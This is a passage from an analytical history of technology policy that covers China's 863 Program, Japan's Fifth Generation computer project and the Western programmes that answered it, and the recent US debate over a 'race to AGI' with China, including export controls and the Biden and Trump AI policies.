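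Toffler and the other futurists may have had more effect on the content of the programme. Its civilian emphasis is hard to attribute to them because so many other people wanted it. According to Gewirtz, the scientists proposed putting civilian interests first, and when experts split over the question in April 1986, Deng decided in favour of civilian uses. The priority given to biotechnology is more likely to reflect the futurists' influence. *Xinmin Weekly* reports that even biologists were surprised to see their field ranked first, since China's modern biotechnology industry had produced nothing as late as 1980. None of the four scientists was a biologist. Zhao had singled out genetic engineering in 1983, in the speech where he listed his futurist reading, and he raised bioengineering again less than three weeks after Deng's note. This evidence is circumstantial, since biotechnology was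 also attracting investors all over the world and China had a billion people to feed.

China would therefore probably have had a state programme for advanced technology by the end of the 1980s without *The Third Wave*, though perhaps one that gave less to biologists and more to the armed forces. Zhao's futurism seems to have helped by preparing officials. When Deng wanted an answer quickly, Zhao had a trained staff who had spent two years on the subject. On The China Project's *Sinica Podcast*, Gewirtz similarly describes getting ahead of the information revolution as a goal that Deng and Zhao worked on together, out of fear that China would be left behind again.

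### What Zhao kept and what he dropped

Zhao kept the urgency of *The Third Wave*, its focus on computers and genetics, and its claim that a poor country could join in early. He dropped its theory of history and its chapters on family life and democracy. In September 1988 Zhao, by then the Party's general secretary, received the Tofflers at the leadership compound in Beijing. When they asked him how free expression related to innovation, he answered that "stability is necessary to make democratic advances".

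Zhao Ziyang gave up part of the idea of leapfrogging. By the Party Congress of October 1987, he was asking the country to promote "the traditional industrial revolution" while catching up with the new one. The 863 Program was similarly cautious. The scientists who proposed it described it as a plan for keeping pace with foreign high technology, and its outline aimed to narrow the gap with advanced countries. This meant following the path those countries had taken, whereas Toffler had suggested a different one.

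The economy did not follow Toffler's route either. Naughton finds that growth came mainly from reforms that freed one sector after another. Farmers gained control of their land and soon produced surpluses. Villages then opened workshops and factories, which made cheap, simple goods in enormous quantities and competed with the state's monopolies. In Toffler's terms, this was a late and very fast second wave. It was one reason planners' forecasts kept being wrong. The five-year plan for 1991 to 1995 projected that output would grow by a third, but it grew by 76 per cent.

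### What the programme achieved

Zhao's fall from power did not harm the 863 Program. In April 1991 Deng wrote the inscription "Develop high technology, achieve industrialization" for it and for the Torch Program, a 1988 scheme to bring new technology to market. The 863 Program was useful to Zhao's successors, who could support it without mentioning that he had organised it.

Official accounts credit the program with a great deal. Vice-minister Ma Songde (2006) told a review meeting that it had completed all its tasks for 2001 to 2005 and produced many major results. Liu Zhaohui (2019), a reporter for *Xinmin Weekly*, opens his history by listing modern successes that he says rest on it, including high-speed trains, stealth fighters and hybrid rice. Chinese farmers were already growing hybrid rice in the 1970s, before the program began.

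The programme's best-documented achievement is human spaceflight, which shows how slowly the programme could work. Deng had cancelled an earlier astronaut project in 1978. The space committee of the 863 Program revived the idea in 1987, and its members then argued about whether to build a capsule, a space plane or a shuttle. In July 1988 they scored the shuttle at 84 points and the capsule at 83.69, but chose the capsule. Opponents objected that the Americans and Soviets had done the same thing decades earlier for little return, and the Politburo did not approve the project until September 1992. China put its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003. Kulacki and Lewis credit the debate that Reagan's speech set off with reviving the idea.

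Zhi and Pearson, who followed the 863 Program over its thirty years, think its most lasting effect was on how the government paid for science. Under the old system, ministries shared out research money and kept most of it. One official estimated that the ministry kept 80 per cent of the funds for integrated circuits and left 20 per cent for research institutes in the rest of the country. The founding scientists opposed this system. The programme's money went from the finance ministry, through a State Council committee, to a chief scientist and then to the researchers, and committees of experts chose projects on merit. Other state programmes copied the method, and competitive grants gradually became normal.

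The experts then lost control of the programme. After Deng's inscription of 1991, officials added large special projects for industrial products, and in 1992 they took over the funding of these projects. From 1994 to 2000 the special projects used more than half of the budget. When the original fifteen-year mandate ended, the new science ministry renewed the programme with 15 billion yuan for 2001 to 2005, more than it had received in all the years before. By 2006 the scientists were only advisers. Proposals went through nine stages, and most took more than 200 days to get through the first seven. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, lists patents and other intellectual property among the measures of a project's success, so research teams had a reason to produce patents whether or not anyone needed them.

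The electric-vehicle project was the largest of these. Wan Gang, a specialist in electric vehicles, became science minister in 2007, a year before the promised green Olympics in Beijing. His ministry divided 7.5 billion yuan among 432 universities, firms and institutes. It approved the demonstration fleet for the Games in less than a month, and Zhi and Pearson cite an account that casts doubt on how well the vehicles worked. They use the episode to show how officials guessed what their leaders wanted and hurried to supply it. The government ended the 863 Program in 2016, after years of complaints that it was ineffective and that insiders favoured their friends.

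The programme's small size also limits what it can explain. Naughton sees it mainly as a better way of distributing research grants, and judges the sums small until well into this century. Deng Xin'an, in *Thoughts on the System of China's S&T Programmes*, counted some twenty state research programmes started since 1982. In 1996 high-technology research, which on the civilian side was chiefly the 863 Program, received about 17 per cent of the funding for the eight largest programmes. The rest went mostly to applied development, such as bringing existing techniques into factories and farms.

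Gewirtz suggests that China's 2017 AI strategy may draw partly on Zhao's vision. He points to Wang Huning, one of the Party's most senior ideologists, who cited Toffler repeatedly in the 1990s. But Wang had read Toffler as a young academic, like most educated Chinese of his generation, and his footnotes show only that he still referred to the book.

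## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western response

At an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, officials of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and hold a conversation. The officials thought Japan's computer industry had already caught up and needed a new purpose, whereas China's leaders were looking for a stage of development to skip. The plan alarmed computer scientists and politicians abroad. Within about three years, the United States, Britain and the European Community had started large computing programmes of their own.

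### What the ministry announced and why

Computer makers counted generations by components. Nilsson (2009), in *The Japanese Create a Stir*, lists vacuum tubes, transistors, small chips and late-1970s chips that held a whole processor. Nearly all these machines carried out one instruction at a time. The fifth generation would use many processors in parallel, and its basic operation would be a step of logical reasoning rather than arithmetic.

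A committee chose this design after three years and more than a hundred meetings. Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, explained its reasoning in an account reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). MITI's earlier projects had helped Japanese companies catch up with foreign ones. Now that they had, the ministry wanted to take risks on original science and share the results with the world. According to a visitor's trip report, *The fifth generation project*, the Japanese also hoped to refute the accusation that they exploited foreign knowledge and contributed none of their own.

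In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, the computer scientist Brian Gaines suggested a commercial motive. He calculated that chipmakers were already producing about 25 chips a year for every person on Earth. He argued that only households could absorb the coming surplus, and they would not buy computers that took training to use. Machines that understood speech and gave expert advice would solve the problem.

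The committee's firm targets were a prototype with 1,000 processors and a speed of between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. The promised abilities were much vaguer and more ambitious. In *The fifth generation*, a magazine extract from their 1983 book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) reported that the computers would converse in ordinary language, understand pictures, learn and make decisions. They expected companies to match or exceed the roughly $450 million that the government would provide. A 1980s computer magazine, kept online by World of Spectrum, gave the aims as 95 per cent accuracy with continuous speech and 90 per cent in translation between Japanese and English.

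Much of this plan for originality came from abroad. Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had invented its programming method, and researchers at MIT had developed some of its ideas about parallel machines. MITI's planners had also consulted Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI specialist. The vision of the future behind the plan was partly foreign too. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote Ezra Vogel, an American scholar of Japan, who wrote that the idea of a knowledge-based postindustrial society became "a great rage in Japan's leading circles" after the sociologist Daniel Bell and others proposed it. Vogel added that Japanese leaders had valued knowledge above other resources long before they read Bell.

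MITI would almost certainly have started some computer project without these ideas. In January 1982 it also began a separate eight-year programme for conventional supercomputers, which did not depend on any theory of postindustrial society. The imported ideas better explain why MITI chose to develop a reasoning machine than why it funded computer research at all.

In April 1982 the government and eight electronics companies opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in a Tokyo high-rise. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that his researchers be under 35. About forty of them, mostly on three-year loans from the companies, sat at long tables in one room. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August, the only computing equipment there was a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and some terminals.

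### How a machine reasons from stored facts

In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out how to use them to answer a question. ICOT began with Colmerauer's language, Prolog. In an invented example, a pharmacist has stored four facts and one rule:

```
takes(sato, vitamin_c).
takes(sato, warfarin).
thins_blood(warfarin).
thins_blood(aspirin).
unsafe(Drug, Person) :- thins_blood(Drug), takes(Person, Other), thins_blood(Other).
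```

The last line means that a drug is unsafe for a person if it thins the blood and the person already takes another drug that does so. The pharmacist asks whether aspirin is unsafe for Mrs Sato. The computer matches the question to the rule, which splits it into three smaller questions. It finds that aspirin thins the blood. It then looks for something Mrs Sato takes and finds vitamin C, but it has no stored fact that vitamin C thins the blood. So it goes back, finds that she also takes warfarin, which does thin the blood, and answers yes after about half a dozen steps.

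Going back to try another possibility is called backtracking. Parallel processors could help by trying possibilities at the same time, with one checking vitamin C while another checked warfarin. But Prolog tries possibilities in a fixed order, and Furukawa called its lack of concurrency a serious problem. His colleague Kazunori Ueda designed a replacement, which became the core of the project's main language, KL1. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that a KL1 program tests the condition at the head of each rule, commits to the first rule that passes, and never goes back.

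This made parallel computing much easier, but it gave up some of the logic. If the pharmacist's program committed to vitamin C, it would never get to warfarin and would miss the danger. She would have to write the search through Mrs Sato's medicines herself. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* argues that this loss was unavoidable, because a system that acts in the world cannot take its actions back, and complete logical search depends on being able to abandon any path.

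The larger difficulty was the number of paths a program might have to search. If ten facts or rules might apply at every step, a chain of ten steps has up to 10¹⁰ possible paths. The fastest machine ICOT hoped to build, at a billion inferences a second, could check them all in ten seconds. A chain of fifteen steps would take it more than eleven days, and one of eighteen steps about thirty years. In this example, a thousand processors working together perfectly could search chains only three steps longer than one processor could in the same time. Programmers who know which paths look promising can tell the computer and avoid most of the search.

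People also had to write the machine's rules. Doctors sometimes prescribe aspirin and warfarin together on purpose, so a pharmacist's rule against combining them needs exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. A pharmacist could perhaps list them all for drugs, but conversation is much harder. If a patient's daughter says that her mother "came off the rat poison in March", a nurse who knows that warfarin was first sold to kill rats would understand at once, but the machine would understand only if a programmer had foreseen the joke. Nobody knew how to write rules for recognising the word "aspirin" in any speaker's voice, or for recognising a face. ICOT's researchers did study forms of logic in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion, but faster inference could not supply knowledge that nobody had written down.

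### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

Feigenbaum had led the development of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, in chemistry and medicine. Pamela McCorduck was a science writer who had published a history of AI. John McCarthy, an AI pioneer who had created the programming language LISP, identified two main claims in their book in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). The first was that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s. The second was that America would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete with Japan.

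They supported the first claim with economic history, arguing that land, labour and capital had made nations rich in the past and that knowledge would do so in future. They supported the second by arguing that Japan had to lead the new industry because it had no natural resources, and that its better-designed products would then win markets everywhere. They thought America might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" and needed a national plan like the space shuttle programme.

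Feigenbaum had a stake in both claims because any such plan would fund his kind of research. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) traces his campaign to the 1970s, when the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, lost patience with AI researchers' unkept promises and cut their funding. Feigenbaum praised the project in an invited speech at the Tokyo conference and called for international cooperation. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. Garvey concludes that the threat of Japan replaced the promises that funders no longer believed. Feigenbaum had been a student of Herbert Simon, whose fellow advisers had passed up the chance to use a Soviet threat the same way in 1963 by calling the CIA's account of Soviet cybernetics a fairy story.

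Feigenbaum had a stake in his claims about the project, but that did not make them false. Expert systems had begun to earn money, as McCarthy agreed, and the Japanese had based their project partly on Feigenbaum's work. He may have sincerely believed that they would succeed with it. The weakest step in his argument was inferring Japan's capability from its plan. ICOT had forty researchers and almost no computers when he visited, and no plans for a commercial product.

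McCarthy expected ICOT to build its parallel machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that it would make them intelligent within ten years, because he thought common sense required fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one". He thought the problem was unsuitable for young engineers on loan from computer companies for three years.

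McCarthy also objected to the kind of American response being proposed, although he thought Feigenbaum and McCorduck were properly cautious about it. He argued that the Apollo programme had succeeded by cutting everything outside the plan, which would be disastrous when nobody could predict which research would matter. He also thought a single national plan might go to the group with the best political skills, and recalled that in 1960 the government had refused to support the approach that led to modern integrated circuits. He wanted officials to judge researchers' own proposals instead. He had a stake in this too, since he worked on common sense and would have been among the applicants.

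The book's other well-known critic, Joseph Weizenbaum, pointed out that, according to what Simon and Allen Newell had written 25 years earlier, Japan's ambitions were already close to fulfilment. The two had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

### What Western governments and companies funded

Thirteen American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and chose Admiral Bobby Inman to run it. MCC already existed when McCarthy drafted his review in late 1983, and he welcomed it because companies would now pay for basic research that only the government had supported. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* called MCC the most direct business answer to the Japanese project.

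DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983, proposed spending about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence technology". DARPA chose three military applications, partly to force the technology forward: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle. The budget was to rise from $50 million in the first year to $150 million in the third.

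Britain's Alvey Programme brought companies and universities together to work on chips, software, knowledge-based systems and the ways people use computers. The European Community's version, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT), funded joint research by companies in different member states. Garvey puts Alvey at $500 million and ESPRIT at $1.5 billion over five years.

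The Japanese government spent far less on the Fifth Generation project than Western governments spent responding to it. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. Alvey's budget alone was larger. DARPA eventually spent $1 billion, which brings the total for the three Western government programmes to about $3 billion, seven times the Japanese figure. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, draws lessons from the episode for today's rivalry between the United States and China.

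Many people at the time called MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey a direct response to Japan. *Project START*, an article in a leading computing journal, describes them that way, and two European scientists who evaluated the Japanese project agreed. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, wrote that ESPRIT was largely a political answer to it. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called all three programmes a direct consequence of it. But both men were describing the project's benefits to its sponsors, and neither needed to ask what would have happened without it.

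The evidence is best for Strategic Computing. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, credits the original idea to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn pictured a pyramid with chip-making at the bottom, then computer design, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* (Nilsson, 2013) points to rapid progress in all these areas by the early 1980s. Military planners had their own reasons for wanting faster computers, and the Reagan administration was raising defence spending anyway.

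Japan was more useful for selling the programme than for designing it. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied Kahn's idea to the defence build-up and to congressional worries about Japanese competition. He also insisted on naming specific applications. Kahn thought this was a fool's errand because research was so uncertain, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The plan's executive summary justified the programme by military need and technical opportunity and did not mention Japan, but the plan's subtitle begins "New-Generation Computing Technology", which is very close to ICOT's full name. Without the Japanese project, DARPA would probably have had a smaller programme with much the same design.

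The three other responses are harder to separate from ordinary competition. Japanese companies were already winning markets in cars and semiconductors, and American chipmakers had a second research consortium of their own, the Semiconductor Research Corporation. MITI's separate supercomputer programme targeted an established market that American firms led. Gaines complained that much of the press had lumped the two Japanese projects together, so some of the alarm about thinking machines was about supercomputers. In Europe, Simon Nora and Alain Minc had written their analysis of computing for the French government before the Tokyo conference.

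Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book cannot have caused everything that followed it, either, because the British government published the report behind Alvey in 1982, a year before the book appeared. The Tokyo announcement probably did more to start these programmes, and the book helped to explain them to the public and to Congress. The announcement's effect cannot be tested against a control group, because every rich country with a computer industry heard it. It most likely affected the programmes' timing and size, and the prominence of AI in them. Gaines thought the Japanese had made AI respectable overnight, and Michard recalled that policy-makers had previously regarded it as a research toy. An American paper from the mid-1980s, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) has published, concluded that the Japanese "may have done a great service".

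### The project in 1992

By the late 1980s ICOT's leaders were describing a narrower project. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Fuchi told translation researchers that he was supplying basic technologies for future systems like theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) reported that the Japanese had brought a machine the size of two refrigerators to a laboratory near Chicago. It had 16 processors and could not talk, and a version with 64 processors was too heavy to ship. Fuchi told the reporters that the main goal was now parallel processing, not language comprehension. Yet when MITI approved the final stage, Tech Monitor still expected a machine with 1,000 processors that could interpret human speech.

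The finished system came close to the firm targets. The largest machine had 512 processors and another had 256. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reached a total of about 1,000 only by counting the processors of several machines together. A 1993 evaluation by Feigenbaum and colleagues put the speed at 150 million inferences a second, near the bottom of the planned range. The processors worked together well. For example, one theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one.

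The project did not deliver the abilities it had promised. ICOT could show programs for legal reasoning, genetics and other specialised fields, but Feigenbaum and colleagues found that these were only demonstrations and that nobody used them in ordinary work. Michard admired the machine and its language but thought other researchers had done similar things on ordinary computers. Most of the software needed ICOT's special hardware, which made it hard to try elsewhere, so the government paid for two more years of work to move it to standard machines. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs (2009)* blames the failure on the Japanese manufacturers, who refused to turn the hardware into products. The manufacturers had good reasons, because customers wanted cheap general-purpose computers that ran the programs they already had.

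In the first week of June 1992, ICOT held a conference in Tokyo and invited foreign experts to evaluate the results. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, called the project an outstanding success. On 5 June, the *New York Times* called the project Japan's "Lost Generation" (the story is reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The reporter wrote that it was "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and failing to produce technology the industry wanted.

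Bibel attributed the disagreement over the project to the different standards people used to judge it. An accountant would check the results against the 1981 plan item by item, and Bibel thought that the core targets had been met. A journalist would compare the results with public expectations. An economist would look for economic impact, which Bibel put at "probably close to zero". He preferred to ask how the world differed from one without the project, and he counted the Western programmes and hundreds of newly trained Japanese researchers in its favour. He acknowledged that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and had given an invited lecture at the Tokyo conference.

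Training is the best-supported of these benefits. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992), who had worked alongside the Japanese researchers, described engineers from rival companies cooperating, using electronic mail and publishing abroad, all unusual in Japanese corporate research at the time. Even the *New York Times* credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

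### Was it a failure?

Colin Garvey, a historian of AI, thinks the usual verdict that the Fifth Generation failed depends on a foreign misunderstanding. In a historical article, he describes it as the first large national AI project free of military influence and corporate profit motives. American experts portrayed this open research project as a threat to their country's dominance, and governments believed them. When Japan did not take over the computer industry, Americans remembered the project as a failure.

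The *New York Times* story supports him more than its reporter probably intended. The reporter treated the ministry's offer to give away the software, even to foreigners, as an admission of defeat and a sharp contrast with its original ambitions. But the organisers had promised from the start to share their results. An American scientist who hosted the 1989 demonstration told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Japanese were "completely open to us".

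Western programmes were also judged more leniently. By 1993 Strategic Computing had cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project and had not produced the machine intelligence it promised either. Roland and Shiman credit it with remarkable technical successes, and its managers continued the stronger parts under the name high-performance computing. Garvey found little sign that anybody held Strategic Computing, MCC, Alvey or ESPRIT to the standard applied to Japan. He quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money."

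Still, the commercial ambitions came from Japan. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote the Japanese announcement as saying that the project would foster technology "for our own computer industry" and give the country "bargaining power". Eight manufacturers had joined ICOT and lent it their engineers, presumably hoping to get something they could sell. Garvey is right that MITI planned no products, but it hoped that products would eventually follow. The idea of talking machines also came from Japan. Bibel is probably right that the first report included its vision of knowledge processing for political reasons and that the public mistook this for a list of targets, but the vision helped to win the budget.

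People in Japan were disappointed too. Fuchi told the *New York Times* that people had called the project too reckless ten years earlier, and that Japanese and foreign critics now blamed it for missing "such grand goals". Feigenbaum and colleagues found the manufacturers disenchanted because ICOT had relied on a language outside the mainstream and had not produced a stream of applications that customers found effective. Although the project met most of its engineering targets, it failed by the standards of both its members and its rivals. McCarthy had forecast almost exactly this outcome in 1983, after a single visit and a question about common sense.

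## The race to AGI in United States policy

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang was the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers and sells to the Pentagon. Edward Feigenbaum had similarly warned Americans in the 1980s about a reasoning machine that Japan's government had publicly promised to build. China's government promised in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the idea that the United States and China are racing to build AGI came mostly from American companies, researchers and essayists.

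The idea of a race to AGI combines four claims: AGI is near, it will arrive suddenly, the first country to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over every other country, and China is racing to be that country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes how companies used this story to ask for contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. The article acknowledges that some of the people telling the story sincerely believe it. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

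### The evidence for the four claims

Company leaders did much to spread the claim that AGI is near. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that it would arrive within five years, and their companies were spending enormous sums based on that prediction.

The best-known argument that AGI could arrive soon is *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He argued that the computing power used to train the largest models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. He compared the abilities of GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of a small child, and the abilities of GPT-4, released four years later, to those of a clever high-school student. Aschenbrenner thought another four years would bring a jump of the same size, which made AGI by 2027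 "strikingly plausible".

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. The team held about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people.

*AI 2027* based its timeline on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can do reliably, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI 2027* starts from a horizon of 30 minutes and has OpenBrain build a "superhuman coder" when the horizon passes about a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double twelve times. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take until the spring of 2029. *AI 2027* instead assumes that each doubling takes 15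 per cent less time than the one before, which cuts the total to 23 months and puts the coder in early 2027, about two years sooner.

The claim that AGI will arrive suddenly depends on the same assumption, because AI doing AI research is expected to cause the speed-up. AI 2027 expresses this as a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 10 that June. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which no company can increase so fast, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster makes overall progress only about five times faster. In the scenario, other bottlenecks mean that the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, working at thirty times human speed, only quadruples the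 pace of algorithmic research. All these figures were guesses in 2025, and AI 2027 warns that its forecasts beyond 2026 are much less certain.

In a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give a decisive military advantage. He begins with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and the Iraqis at least 20,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would amount to at least twenty years of military progress, comparable to the coalition's lead in 1991.

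Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on how much AI speeds up military research than on the length of the American lead. If AI only doubled the pace, a two-year lead would be worth four years, and gaps of that size have been common between rival armies. The United States would also have to build the weapons, although he expects robot factories to help. Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. He answers that better sensors could find submarines and that millions of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch. That is conceivable, but no one has shown it, and the United States failed to turn its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 into lasting dominance.

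A lead in software is also easy to lose. Aschenbrenner thought that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. A government that believes AGI would give a decisive advantage and is easy to steal should worry first about security, since a company that races ahead with poor security also helps China.

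Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead long enough to let it pause and check that its systems were under control. He thought a country two years ahead could stop for six months to do this, but would not dare to if it were only two months ahead. He considered a treaty with China "fanciful" because each side would have too much to gain by breaking it.

The claim that China is racing for AGI had the least evidence behind it. According to *Transformer*, which cites the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Aschenbrenner wrote more cautiously about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, and recommended planning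 for an all-out Chinese effort. *AI 2027* has this happen in mid-2026, when its fictional Chinese leader merges the country's AI laboratories. China's actual published plans were mostly about using AI in the economy. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Lindsay's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that the argument for running as fast as possible because China will not slow down is "complete BS".

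### The commission of 2021 and the chip controls of 2022

In the earlier cases somebody had to bring the story to the government, but here Congress asked for it. A 2018 defence bill set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) lists Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the fifteen members. All of these companies sell computing services to the government.

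The commission approved its 750-page report on 1 March 2021. It found that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The members wrote that "we must win the AI competition" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). They asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

The contact and the vocabulary are therefore beyond dispute. The Pentagon's request for AI funding also rose, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though this was less than the commissioners wanted. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to them. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, had been urging companies to work with the military on AI since 2019, citing China, and the Pentagon would surely have spent more anyway on a technology that was improving so quickly. The commission's warning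 was also more ordinary than Aschenbrenner's. It concerned leadership in AI over ten years and did not depend on AGI or a sudden takeoff.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, drawing on a report in *Wired*, traces the key work on the restrictions to a few officials who had known each other at a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. People who thought about AI in terms of catastrophe and dominance were therefore involved before the decision. This is better evidence of contact between futurist ideas and policymakers than most of the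 historical cases provide.

The controls less clearly meet the test of vocabulary. The Commerce Department justified them by pointing to supercomputers, weapons and human rights abuses, not AGI. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. His phrase is close to Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead", but it came nearly two years before the essay. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and *Transformer* itself dates the administration's serious concern about AGI to the period after that.

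Some further restriction was likely under any president who regarded China as a military rival. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China. The officials from CSET probably had more influence on what the controls targeted than on whether there would be controls. They aimed them at the chips used to train large AI models, when few people in government thought that such models mattered much. Kokotajlo had predicted sweeping controls on AI chips in August 2021, more than a year before they came. He may have been a shrewd forecaster, or he may have known what people in his circle were recommending.

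After ChatGPT's release, the AGI story took hold in the White House. Officials began to talk about short timelines, fast takeoffs and decisive advantage. In January 2025 *Axios* journalists wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". By then the administration had ordered companies to test their most powerful models and share the results with the government before releasing the models. It had also set up an AI Safety Institute to run its own tests. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his version of a strategy he credited to RAND. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep the best chips from their rivals, and offer those rivals a share of the benefits in return for political change.

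### One race and two opposite policies

Trump revoked Biden's order on testing on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that the president had been right to revoke the order. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it, so Sacks was using the race to justify a policy that his side already had.

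Vice President JD Vance took the same position at an AI summit in Paris three weeks later. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). He told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Under Biden, officials had feared that China would reach AGI first, so they restricted its access to chips and asked American companies to test their models. Trump's officials kept the idea of a race but changed what counted as winning. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and he preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to pushing China into making its own. The plan called for exporting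 American technology widely, removing regulations, building data centres faster and discouraging states from passing their own AI laws.

The dispute between the two strategies depends on whether AGI is near and decisive. If it is, selling chips to a rival is reckless, whatever the profits. If AI is more like electricity, the country whose equipment everybody uses gains most, and banning chip sales gives Huawei a protected market. Both sides talked so much about winning that their disagreement over what there was to win was easy to miss.

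Each version also had natural supporters in business. Anthropic wanted tight controls on chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls. OpenAI's submission to the White House for the *AI Action Plan* mentions China more than thirty times and cites it in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

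Companies used the same argument against state laws. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that the slogan worked.

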